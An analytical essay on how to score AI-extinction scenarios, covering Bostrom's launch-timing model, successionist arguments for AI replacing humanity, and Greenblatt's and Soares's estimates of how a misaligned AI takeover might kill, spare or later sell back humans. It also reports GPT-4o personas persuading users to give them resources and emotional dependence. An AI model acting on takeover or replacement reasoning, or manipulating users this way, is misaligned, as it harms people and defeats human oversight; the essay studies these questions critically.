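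Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Torres takes a broader view and would count the victims of an extinction in 2300 as fully as those of one next year. Bostrom's calculation leaves out the victims in 2300 because none of them is alive now.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of that, launching raises life expectancy if

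(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about medicine and the assumption that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. The table varies both. Bostrom gives the first threshold, and the others follow from the same comparison.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | How people value future years | Highest risk at which launching is better |
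|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | All equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Each extra year adds somewhat less | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 3% less for each year of waiting | 44% |
| 60 years | All equally | 33% |

The second row uses a mild form of diminishing value that Bostrom takes from health economics. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone who wanted much better odds than the row's formula implies would have a lower threshold.

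In practice people can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. During each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying. In Bostrom's model, if the current risk from launching is 20%, another year of safety work must cut it by about 2 percentage points to justify the delay. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the AI soon becomes safe, and very slow progress does too, because waiting achieves little.

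In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Safety researchers could make their fastest progress during that pause because they would have the actual system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work underground or coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters.

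The best launch date varies from person to person. At a 20% risk, someone who expects to live five more years should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by about 16 percentage points. For someone who expects 60 more years, a cut of about 1.3 points is enough. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

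### The people who would have lived

Counting only harm to existing people leaves out everyone who might have been born later. If everyone alive today is equally content either way, voluntary extinction gets the same score as another billion years of flourishing, which Sidgwick would have found absurd.

An equivalence theorist can argue that nobody is worse off if humanity ends this way, because people who are never born do not exist to miss out on their lives. This argument is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Parfit's view that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody.

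A more conciliatory reply is to count living people's wishes about the future among their interests. Most people now alive want their grandchildren to have good lives and the things they value to outlast them, so extinction would frustrate their wishes even if it came after their deaths. On this view, the future gets only as much weight as living people give it, and it would get none if an AI persuaded everyone to stop caring about it.

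Others accept the omission because they don't treat the view as complete. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the best timeline overall also depends on other important factors. A reader complained in a discussion of the paper that people would quote the calculation in favour of speed anyway, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of existing people could be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share the decision. That seems reasonable, but a parliament that gave even a modest share of votes to people who care about future generations might well reject a 90% risk.

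### Gambling with other people's lives

No AI company has asked 8 billion people for their consent, as a surgeon asks a patient before operating. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection personal in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58, and he writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström reaches 65 or dies in an AI apocalypse. He finds the case for going faster abhorrent in the present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, a man of 58 should be keener on an early launch than most people because he has less time to wait, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to accept the risk for him.

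Average life expectancy also doesn't reflect how the deaths come about. At a 96% risk of extinction, launching superintelligence raises the average from 40 years to 56 (0.04 × 1,400). A lottery that killed 96% of people at random and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise it by the same amount, and nearly everyone would call that mass murder. A defender of the launch can point out that the lottery's winners live because the losers die, whereas with superintelligence everyone shares the same outcome. That is a moral difference, but an analyst has to account for it separately because life expectancy is the same in both cases.

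Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and they think these people's public lives suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition might also make them feel forced to take the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then not reduce the danger, because such actors would use the extra safety to launch sooner.

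Bostrom's best answer is that not launching is also a decision about other people's lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a ban would take away whatever chance superintelligence gives them. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. Launching stops raising life expectancy when the risk reaches 97%, but a planner could accept that figure and still think a 10% risk far too high to impose on anyone.

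Finneron-Burns's contractualism lets us consider both complaints without adding up years. A healthy 20-year-old could object to a principle that lets a company risk her life, and a dying man could object to one that denies him his only chance of a cure. Which objection is stronger depends on whether failing to save someone is as serious as killing them, and most people think it isn't. A referendum would help, but if 60% of the world voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction, the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would face that risk against their will.

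## The case for counting replacement by AI as a possible success

An analyst who counts only the harm to living people gives an extinction scenario the same score whether the AI later fills the galaxy with happy minds or with lifeless machinery. AI successionists consider the difference enormous. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and want to hand the world over to it, even if humans go extinct as a result.

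Hardly any of the writers sympathetic to replacement by AI discuss how to score a scenario branch. Readers usually have to infer that these writers would count some extinction branches as successes from their statements about replacement, which differ.

### Three claims about replacement

People who welcome AI successors, or at least don't mind them, make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Replacement is inevitable.
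- Replacement would be good if the successors had worthwhile lives.
- Replacement would be good if the successors carried intelligence onward, whatever they felt.

The claim that replacement is inevitable is a forecast, so it implies nothing about the score, just as a doctor can call a death inevitable without being glad of it. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* makes this distinction. It accepts that someone certain humanity was finished might take comfort in the AIs that would remain, but objects to people who would choose that ending. The forecast still matters to a planner, because if some AI will replace us whatever anyone does, we can only influence which one. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, distrusts such forecasts because every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history was going. That is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast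 is wrong.

Unlike the claim about worthwhile lives, the claim about intelligence does not make the score depend on how the successors' lives go for the successors themselves. It is often associated with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon whose supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has described e/acc as faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". These statements leave open whether the successors have to feel anything, so attributing the claim about intelligence even to him is an inference.

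The claims lead to different scores for a hypothetical ending in which an AI that feels nothing kills everyone, spreads across the galaxy and proves theorems for a billion years. Anyone who cares about worthwhile lives would score this as zero, because nobody is there to live one, while someone who cares only about intelligence would call it a triumph.

Not every successionist wants to maximise something. *Alignment and Succession*, a post critical of successionism, argues against maximising quantities such as entropy or some formal measure of intelligence. One reader agreed in a comment, but pointed out that someone could simply want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's older models. That would still be successionism, but the argument against maximising wouldn't apply to it.

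### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The most careful defence of replacement rests on the successors' well-being. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should eventually arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. He relies on four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
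2. It will be fairly easy to build them without our faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. We should make later generations much better off whenever we can do it at a "comparatively low cost" to ourselves, even if different people are then born as a result.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could make better use of the land, energy and materials that now support humans.

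Once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, the "good and decent thing" would be to let them replace us.

Shiller defends the principle about future generations by comparing it to climate policy. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for a small economic gain. But a different climate policy would also change who is born, so people in the warmer world can't complain that they would have been better off under it, because they wouldn't have existed. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a population with worse lives over one with better lives. If so, choosing humans over much happier artificial creatures looks wrong for the same reason. Shiller adds that if we had strong reasons not to harm future people and none to benefit them, almost every large policy would be off limits, since nearly all do some harm in the long run.

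Shiller proposes a gradual extinction, without force or suicide. Each generation would have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. People who wanted children could still have them, and he leaves open whether refusing to replace ourselves would be wrong.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life valuable. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures exactly as much imperfection as is good for them, whereas we are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He replies that building a good design from scratch is probably easier than repairing ours, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than we are,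 and that anyone who still wants humans around could keep a token number in small communities.

That last concession affects the score. If 10,000 humans live on in a few villages while artificial creatures run everything else, *Homo sapiens* isn't extinct, and the complete-failure rule doesn't apply. The branch drops to the lowest score if the last villagers die out, although in Shiller's view almost nothing important has changed.

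The argument depends heavily on replacement having a "comparatively low cost". Shiller expects that extinction by falling birth rates "will not harm us too much", and he thinks it is morally irrelevant that our artificial children would be made of silicon. Many people would disagree, because they want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else and, as Kulveit says, most want those children to inherit the future. If giving this up would be a great loss to them, the principle does not require it.

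*Why I Am Not a Successionist* makes a related objection based on loyalty. Its author prefers family members to strangers with similar traits, and wouldn't sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder people could take their place. Shiller would class this preference with biases towards one's own sex or race. That comparison seems too quick, since most people who reject racial loyalty accept loyalty to family. But loyalty is a better reason for refusing to be replaced than for giving the resulting world a low score. A parent can refuse to exchange a child for a more gifted one without believing that the gifted child's life is worth less.

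Shiller says that sceptics can read the paper as a reductio of its assumptions. They can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could know we had made one. They can also hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe future generations very little. He calls doubt about whether we could know we had made an artificial mind "very reasonable", but warns that better science might remove it, and anyone who relied on it would then have no answer to the moral argument.

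### Children, torches and bootloaders

Other defenders of replacement compare AI to a child instead of arguing from premises. Kulveit quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who compares AI to a child that we guide and teach until it becomes its own being. The comparison supports giving up control at some point, but it doesn't support extinction, because parents don't normally expect their children's independence to kill them.

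Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. He organised a symposium about it at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which Vox attended. He told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity might not be its best carrier. He suggested that if AI could carry consciousness further and have far better experiences than ours, we should let it. On this view, an AI that felt nothing would fail as a successor, however intelligent it was.

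A researcher from a major AI company, who sat next to Vox's reporter afterwards, had a lower standard. He was content for humans to die out because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs that were trained on human writing. By that reasoning, almost any descendant of today's language models, even one that made paperclips forever, would be an acceptable successor.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI might well cause our extinction, but he doesn't share their near-certainty. One of his two reasons is that such an AI might itself "be humanity", or at least much of what is worth preserving in humanity, and so count as our "worthy descendants". He says only that this is possible and gives no probability. Most of the post is about his other reason, that designers could make the AI humble, cautious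 and unwilling to act alone.

Elon Musk has come closest to explicitly calling replacement a success. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in August 2014 he tweeted his hope that humans are "not just the biological boot loader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading the main system and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

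*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying and said the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species, and added that Musk had recently suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count morally. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted Musk more mildly, as reframing his old warning while still drawing attention to AI's risks.

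Musk's sentence fits both readings. A future in which people flourish while superintelligence spreads to the stars would meet his condition, and so would one in which an AI kills everyone and then colonises the galaxy. He didn't say that humans have to disappear, but his condition doesn't require any humans to survive or the AI to feel anything.

Musk's other statements don't settle the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded from a long interview that Musk didn't seem very concerned about human survival and would be satisfied if the AIs were conscious and intelligent. That is a stricter condition than the one in the post. In another 2026 interview, described in Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, Musk put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent and said that his feelings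 about AI could go from exhilaration to terror within a day. Someone who regarded extinction as a success would have little reason to feel terror. The post shows only that Musk is willing to describe success without mentioning human survival, and Marcus inferred more than that.

### How a broad meaning of "humanity" changes the score

Schwitzgebel's first reason shows how a definition can lower an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 60% chance that AI kills every member of *Homo sapiens*, and that a third of those futures contain worthy descendants. Although they expect the same deaths, the forecaster who counts the descendants as humanity reports a 40% risk of human extinction, and the one who doesn't reports 60%.

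The definition can also reverse a choice between plans. In the invented example below, plan A is more likely than plan B to kill everyone, but the AI it produces is usually conscious and flourishing. If plan B kills everyone, the AI feels nothing.

| Ending | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and a conscious, flourishing AI civilisation follows | 15% | 0% |
| Everyone dies, and an AI that feels nothing follows | 5% | 10% |
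| Humans survive | 80% | 90% |

Three analysts apply the complete-failure rule, and each chooses the plan with the lower risk of human extinction. The first means *Homo sapiens* by "human". The second uses Greaves and MacAskill's meaning and accepts the conscious AI as a descendant. The third uses Bostrom's meaning.

| Meaning of "humanity" | Extinction risk of plan A | Extinction risk of plan B | Choice |
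|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 20% | 10% | Plan B |
| Includes descendants of comparable moral status | 5% | 10% | Plan A |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | 0% | 0% | No preference |

All three could sign a statement that human extinction must never count as a success. The second would then choose the plan that is twice as likely to kill everyone alive. The third would not object to either plan under this rule, though Bostrom himself would still call the unfeeling AI an existential catastrophe.

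The narrow meaning also has an awkward result. Suppose everyone on Earth freely uploads their mind to a computer, and the uploads are conscious and live happily for a million years. By their own account nobody has died, but no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. An analyst who applies the complete-failure rule with the narrow meaning must score this the same as a massacre.

People already disagree about whether merging with AI would count as survival. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described two possible futures for humanity. We could start up digital intelligence, as a bootloader starts a computer, and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or we could find a way to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes this and argues that uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that we would class them as a new species. Truthdig's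 *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and calls the merge the extinction of our species, while Altman sees it as a way for us to survive. He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", an aim that uploaded and biological people could equally endorse.

Merging with AI may also be only a brief stage before replacement. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander compares it to chess, where for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people can merge with AIs, merging will only slightly narrow the gap between humans and AIs.

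Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the term, which both Vox and Häggström have used, because it covers people who want separate AIs to displace us but leaves out those who want transformed, digital versions of ourselves to take over. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best. Others hope that biological humans and posthumans will coexist. Torres thinks this is totally implausible, since we would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

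The distinction between the two groups is useful, but the label is unfair to some of the people Torres applies it to. Torres cites Dario Amodei's remark that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but grants that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Torres may be right about how such a future would end, but someone who wants coexistence and is too optimistic about it has made a bad forecast and wouldn't score extinction as a success.

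Some of the firmest opponents of AI takeover also have a broad idea of who should inherit the future. *Losing the Future*, another online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they don't much care whether humans, "our descendants or our creations" have two eyes or five in a billion years, as long as the galaxies are full of beings who care about one another and have fun. Faggella might well agree. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him mainly about which AIs we would get. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* itself to last would join them in opposing building superintelligence today, but would hope for a different future.

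### Whether the successors would feel anything

Yudkowsky and Soares fear a future in which machines harvest the energy of every star within ten thousand light years and no one feels any happiness. Their best guess is that a superintelligence wouldn't need consciousness. Deep Blue wouldn't have played chess more efficiently if it had felt pleasure and pain. They also argue that a feature of minds is likely to exist in the distant future mainly if something powerful wants it to. Humans would presumably choose to keep consciousness and happiness. An AI that started without consciousness would have no reason to add it, and one that started conscious might remove its consciousness if that didn't help it achieve its goals.

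When pressed for a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They wouldn't be shocked to be wrong, because pleasure and consciousness are simpler than something like a sense of humour, and training might produce them by accident. If the chances were 40% and 20%, a successionist who wanted happy successors would have an 80% chance of being disappointed.

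Happiness alone might not be enough either. An AI that valued only pleasure might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel it, all having the same experience forever. Yudkowsky and Soares call that an incomprehensible tragedy compared with what could have been, though a strict hedonist would presumably give it a very high score.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, and the answer can't depend only on whether the AI is conscious. A conscious AI might spend its resources on tiny titanium cubes that no one else in the galaxy enjoys, while an unconscious AI might, at least in principle, create billions of worthwhile lives. To score the branch, an analyst needs to know what the AI does with the future as well as what it feels.

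A defender can reply that all this counts only against carelessly chosen successors, while Shiller and Faggella have carefully chosen ones in mind. Kulveit thinks successionists often exploit this distinction by defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable when they are challenged, and otherwise talking as if whatever succession we are likely to get would be good. If a scenario stipulates that the successors are conscious, kind and happy, it should be scored on that basis. But a company about to release an AI can't simply assume that its AI has these traits, and nobody has a test for whether the AI feels anything.

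### Killing everyone to make room

Even an excellent AI successor doesn't excuse killing 8 billion people. Someone might murder a rich relative and build good hospitals with the inheritance, but nobody would call the murder a success. Likewise, an analyst who calls a branch a possible success because of the AI civilisation that follows has scored only the aftermath. Shiller's argument doesn't justify the killing, because it applies only when replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

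The killing is also evidence about the successor, because an AI that cared about giving conscious beings good lives would be less likely to kill those that already exist. Suppose a company might build any of 1,000 different AIs. Of these, 200 would care about giving conscious beings good lives, but 5% of those 200 would kill everyone anyway, perhaps to make room for happier minds. Of the other 800, 80% would kill everyone. In total, 650 of the AIs would kill everyone, and only 10 of those 650, about 1.5%, would care about good lives. An analyst who gave the average extinction branch credit for a 20% chance of worthy successors would be giving it about 13 times too much.

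This doesn't apply when people make way for the AI voluntarily. But such a replacement would be very hard to complete. If 99% of people agreed to have no children, 80 million people would be left to carry on the species. Without force, a single determined community could keep humanity going indefinitely. Shiller's proposal would therefore probably end with fewer humans and many artificial creatures, rather than with extinction. In most branches where no humans are left, something killed them or prevented them from having children, and he doesn't defend those branches.

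### Who agreed to it

Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. That is rhetoric, since some people applauded Faggella in New York, but even Faggella seems to think that few people share his view. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Not all leaders of AI companies want a handover either. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that we should not be okay with one.

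A few people could still impose replacement on everyone else. Schwitzgebel criticises moral theories that tell each person to bring about whatever outcome they judge best. Someone who follows such a theory and can cause the outcome alone will do so, even if 99% of people think it a mistake. A laboratory whose leaders sincerely believed in worthy successors would be in that position. Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence would seek other people's support before doing anything disruptive, and would present both sides of an argument instead of manipulating people. An AI with that character would make a better successor than most, but it would be very unlikely to replace anyone who objected.

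Successionists could reply that people might change their minds as they learned more about the AIs. Kulveit doubts that this would be worth much if people learned it from the AIs themselves. Some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights, though the personas had made no obvious progress in moral philosophy. Later systems will be more persuasive, so even a unanimous vote for extinction after ten years of conversation with a superintelligence might reflect only its skill at persuasion.

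Kulveit would rather leave the decision to a later humanity that has become much wiser, individually and collectively. After long reflection, those people might choose to hand over the world, but they could also refuse, which a handover now would prevent. Shiller could object that each generation of delay means worse lives than the artificial creatures would have had. If he is right about them, that is a real loss, but a small one if the better future could last millions of years, and a mistaken handover would be permanent.

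### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit mainly explains why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they want to think of themselves as good. People also find the prospect of becoming obsolete sad and dislike being on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort by letting the builders see themselves as heroes who are bringing about a better future. Kulveit expects its appeal to grow as very capable AI gets closer.

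The account is plausible, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it, and similar explanations could be given for almost any belief. In a comment on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Richard Ngo objected that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they know a very important secret.

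Kulveit answered that successionism is unusual because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, so its spread needs some other explanation. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the popular versions. Shiller, a philosopher, defends replacement carefully in his paper, but his position is very different from the popular versions. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several examples instead of one, and said he had notes for a similar account of why people believe in AI doom.

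## Whether a later rescue should change the score

A rescue seems a better reason to raise the score of an extinction branch than an AI successor does, because a rescue brings humans back. How much it should raise the score depends on what the rescuers restore and how likely they are to come.

### What comes back

A rescue doesn't undo the killing or the extinction. It can only reduce what people lose afterwards.

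Restoring one person from a scan closely resembles a case in another part of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A machine on Earth records the state of all a man's cells while destroying his body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button to start the scan and feels that he is the same man. In a later version, the machine on Earth leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days left and can talk to the replica who will outlive him.

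Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. By this he meant overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, and he thought any cause of this continuity would be enough, even a scanner. He therefore considered being destroyed and then replicated about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers who think a person is a living animal, or that survival requires the same brain, would say that the man died on Earth and someone else woke up on Mars with his memories.

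If a billion victims are revived and count as the same people who died, an analyst who counts only harm to living people should subtract 40 billion years of life from the loss. If survival requires the same brain, the analyst should subtract nothing, because nobody who died has come back. An analyst who gives the two views equal weight might subtract 20 billion years.

Suppose the AI instead sells copies of one woman's scan to several buyers, a possibility Soares has raised. All the copies remember being her, but they will soon lead different lives, so they can't all be the one woman who died. Parfit considered a similar case, in which surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. He thought the man's relation to each resulting person would contain everything that matters in survival, although neither would be him. But if the analyst counted every copy's years, a buyer could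 offset the whole massacre in the score by running one scan 8 billion times while everyone else stayed dead. It is better to credit each victim at most once and treat the extra copies as new people. If one copy lives freely and the others are exhibits in a zoo, it isn't obvious whose life should count as hers.

A scan doesn't age while nobody runs it, so even a wait of billions of years need not weaken the continuity that Parfit cared about. Changing the mind is a bigger threat to that continuity. Parfit imagined cases in which surgeons replace more and more of him until he is a duplicate of Greta Garbo, and he saw no sharp line at which he would cease to exist. Most people would probably say a man had survived if aliens removed his grief before reviving him, but far fewer would say so if they also removed his love for his children and gave him a passion for being looked at.

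The altered man might be delighted with life in an alien zoo, so his contentment doesn't show that the rescue restored him. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a better test, which counts a modification as death if it happens without informed consent and leaves someone with wildly different preferences. He also counts uploading a person's mind to a computer as death if that person would object on reflection. One of his readers thought that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens, so reviving those people that way would be a poor way to compensate them.

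Growing new humans from stored DNA would not bring back anyone who died, and philosophers of biology disagree about whether it would bring back the species. David Hull argued that a species is a particular lineage, like a family. If animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again, he would have called them a new species. Others define a species by what its members are like, such as their genes or which organisms they can breed with, and on those definitions an extinct species can return.

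Cloning from preserved cells falls in between, because the new animal descends from the old ones. In 2003, scientists cloned the last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees that had died three years earlier, but the newborn died within minutes. The wolf pups that the company Colossal Biosciences presented as dire wolves in 2025 have a weaker claim to being the extinct species, since they are grey wolves with a small number of edited genes. Humans grown from frozen human cells would be more like the bucardo. If aliens built the DNA from a data file, the result probably wouldn't be human on Hull's view, while someone who cares only about genes would see no difference.

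These new humans would have no parents, and no language or history except what the rescuers taught them. They might also have no Earth to live on, since an AI that killed us would want the sunlight and atoms that forests and oceans use. In one online discussion, a writer put the chance that nature would survive if AI destroyed humanity below 0.1%, and a more hopeful reader put it at about 1%.

Reviving actual people restores more of their culture, but only as much as they remember. If rescuers revived 1,000 people at random from a population of 8 billion, a language with 8 million speakers would have, on average, one speaker left. The table compares what the four cases restore.

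| Case | The same people | The species | The culture | Control of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person restored from a scan | One, on Parfit's view of what matters | Only if she gets a human body, and only for her lifetime | What she remembers | No |
| Copies of one scan with several buyers | One at most | As above | What she remembers, several times over | No, because each buyer decides |
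| Altered mind revived after billions of years | Partly, depending on the changes | Only if it gets a human body | What the changes left | No |
| New humans grown from DNA | None | Yes, unless a broken lineage ends a species for good | What the rescuers kept and teach | Only if the rescuers hand it over |

The branch with the brain scans restores much more, because many people return and eventually flourish. But they don't get back the universe as it was, because the AI and their rescuers have had a million years to occupy it. A rescue should therefore raise the score of the aftermath by the value of what it restores, without changing the record of the extinction.

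### Mercy before extinction

A misaligned AI might take over but move people into shelters before it strips the Earth for materials. That branch would end in permanent disempowerment rather than extinction. Sparing people in this way lowers the chance of extinction, while bringing humanity back later only changes what happens after it.

In 2025, Greenblatt published notes, mostly about mercy, on how many people an AI takeover would kill. He warned that they were low-effort and that the topic is very speculative. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at roughly 25%. Someone who gave a takeover a 40% chance would therefore get a 10% chance of extinction overall.

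| Cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% |
| Killing everyone helps the AI take power or keep it | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |

Together these come to about 23%, close to his rounded total. He keeps the last estimate low partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Some readers objected that an AI, unlike a coup's leaders, doesn't need people to rule over.

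Industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had a reason to prevent it, and Greenblatt thinks the AI may well have one. It might care slightly about people, or expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also want to bargain with a distant civilisation, or with whoever is running the simulation it might be in. He attributes very roughly 60% of his hope to such trades and 40% to the AI's kindness.

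The AI wouldn't need much motivation to save people. Greenblatt thinks that building shelters and rounding people up would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least this much motivation, and a 20% chance that such slight motivation would not be enough. That leaves about a 70% chance that it saves most people from the expansion. After allowing for AIs that care a lot more, or that don't expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

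One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still whole galaxies. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth might still prefer the extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, which respects the wishes of beings who already exist. He thinks most humans wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The reply describes humans well, but other readers doubted that an AI would come to share this trait, and there has been no AI takeover to provide evidence.

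We can't infer the chance of a rescue from these estimates. In most of Greenblatt's extinction cases, the AI had too little reason to keep people alive, so it probably had little reason to keep their scans either. There may be exceptions, because he thinks keeping people only as uploads could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI willing to devote a trillionth of its resources to preserving people, but not a billionth, might make backups and let the bodies die. But an AI that released a virus to win power quickly might not yet have been able to scan anyone.

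Uploads also make mercy harder to distinguish from rescue. Greenblatt says that paused uploads count as dead if nobody ever restarts them, which suggests that restarted ones might count as survivors. He doesn't count people as dead if they are content with being uploaded, even though a world of only uploads would have no living *Homo sapiens*. Some branches that are extinction followed by rescue under this terminology could therefore be survival in his figures.

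### Selling backups to aliens

Soares replied to Greenblatt that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably end up distorted, and that existing people are unlikely to be what best satisfies them. He was also sceptical that the AI would keep copies of people and sell them to aliens. He took Greenblatt to think this more likely than not, but considered it a rather narrow outcome, and added that most versions of it involve something most people would call death. He was willing to acknowledge the possibility, but didn't think every warning about AI had to mention it.

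The two disagree less than this suggests. Both expect a takeover to disempower humanity and make the long-term future much worse, even if people survive. Soares compares the best case to life as zoo animals.

Soares had described such a sale in a 2022 essay on bargaining with AI. The AI scans human brains in case it later meets aliens who want to buy the scans, and the buyers let the revived humans live in a small pocket of alien territory. He doesn't see this as a bargain between humanity and the AI, because humanity has been killed and has lost its part of the universe, and its fate then depends on the aliens' competence and compassion.

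This kind of rescue depends on four steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI scans people before killing them, an 80% chance that it keeps the scans safe, a 50% chance that it meets another civilisation, and a 50% chance that this civilisation buys the scans and revives the people. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a rescue is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. These guesses are generous, particularly the first.

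### How far away the buyers are

The wait could be very long. Soares estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, reasoning that a civilisation that began expanding long ago and close to us would already have taken the Earth. He guesses that intelligent life could have evolved here about 100 million years earlier if evolution hadn't stalled at the dinosaurs. If life elsewhere had that head start and spread at close to the speed of light, it would have reached us by now from anywhere within 100 million light-years.

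If aliens at that distance set out at the same time as the AI, and both travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. For them to meet after only a million years, as in the branch with the brain scans, the aliens would have to be within about 2 million light-years today, closer than the Andromeda galaxy. They would already have been travelling towards us for at least 98 million years. We might not have noticed, because light from such a fast expansion would reach us only shortly before the aliens did.

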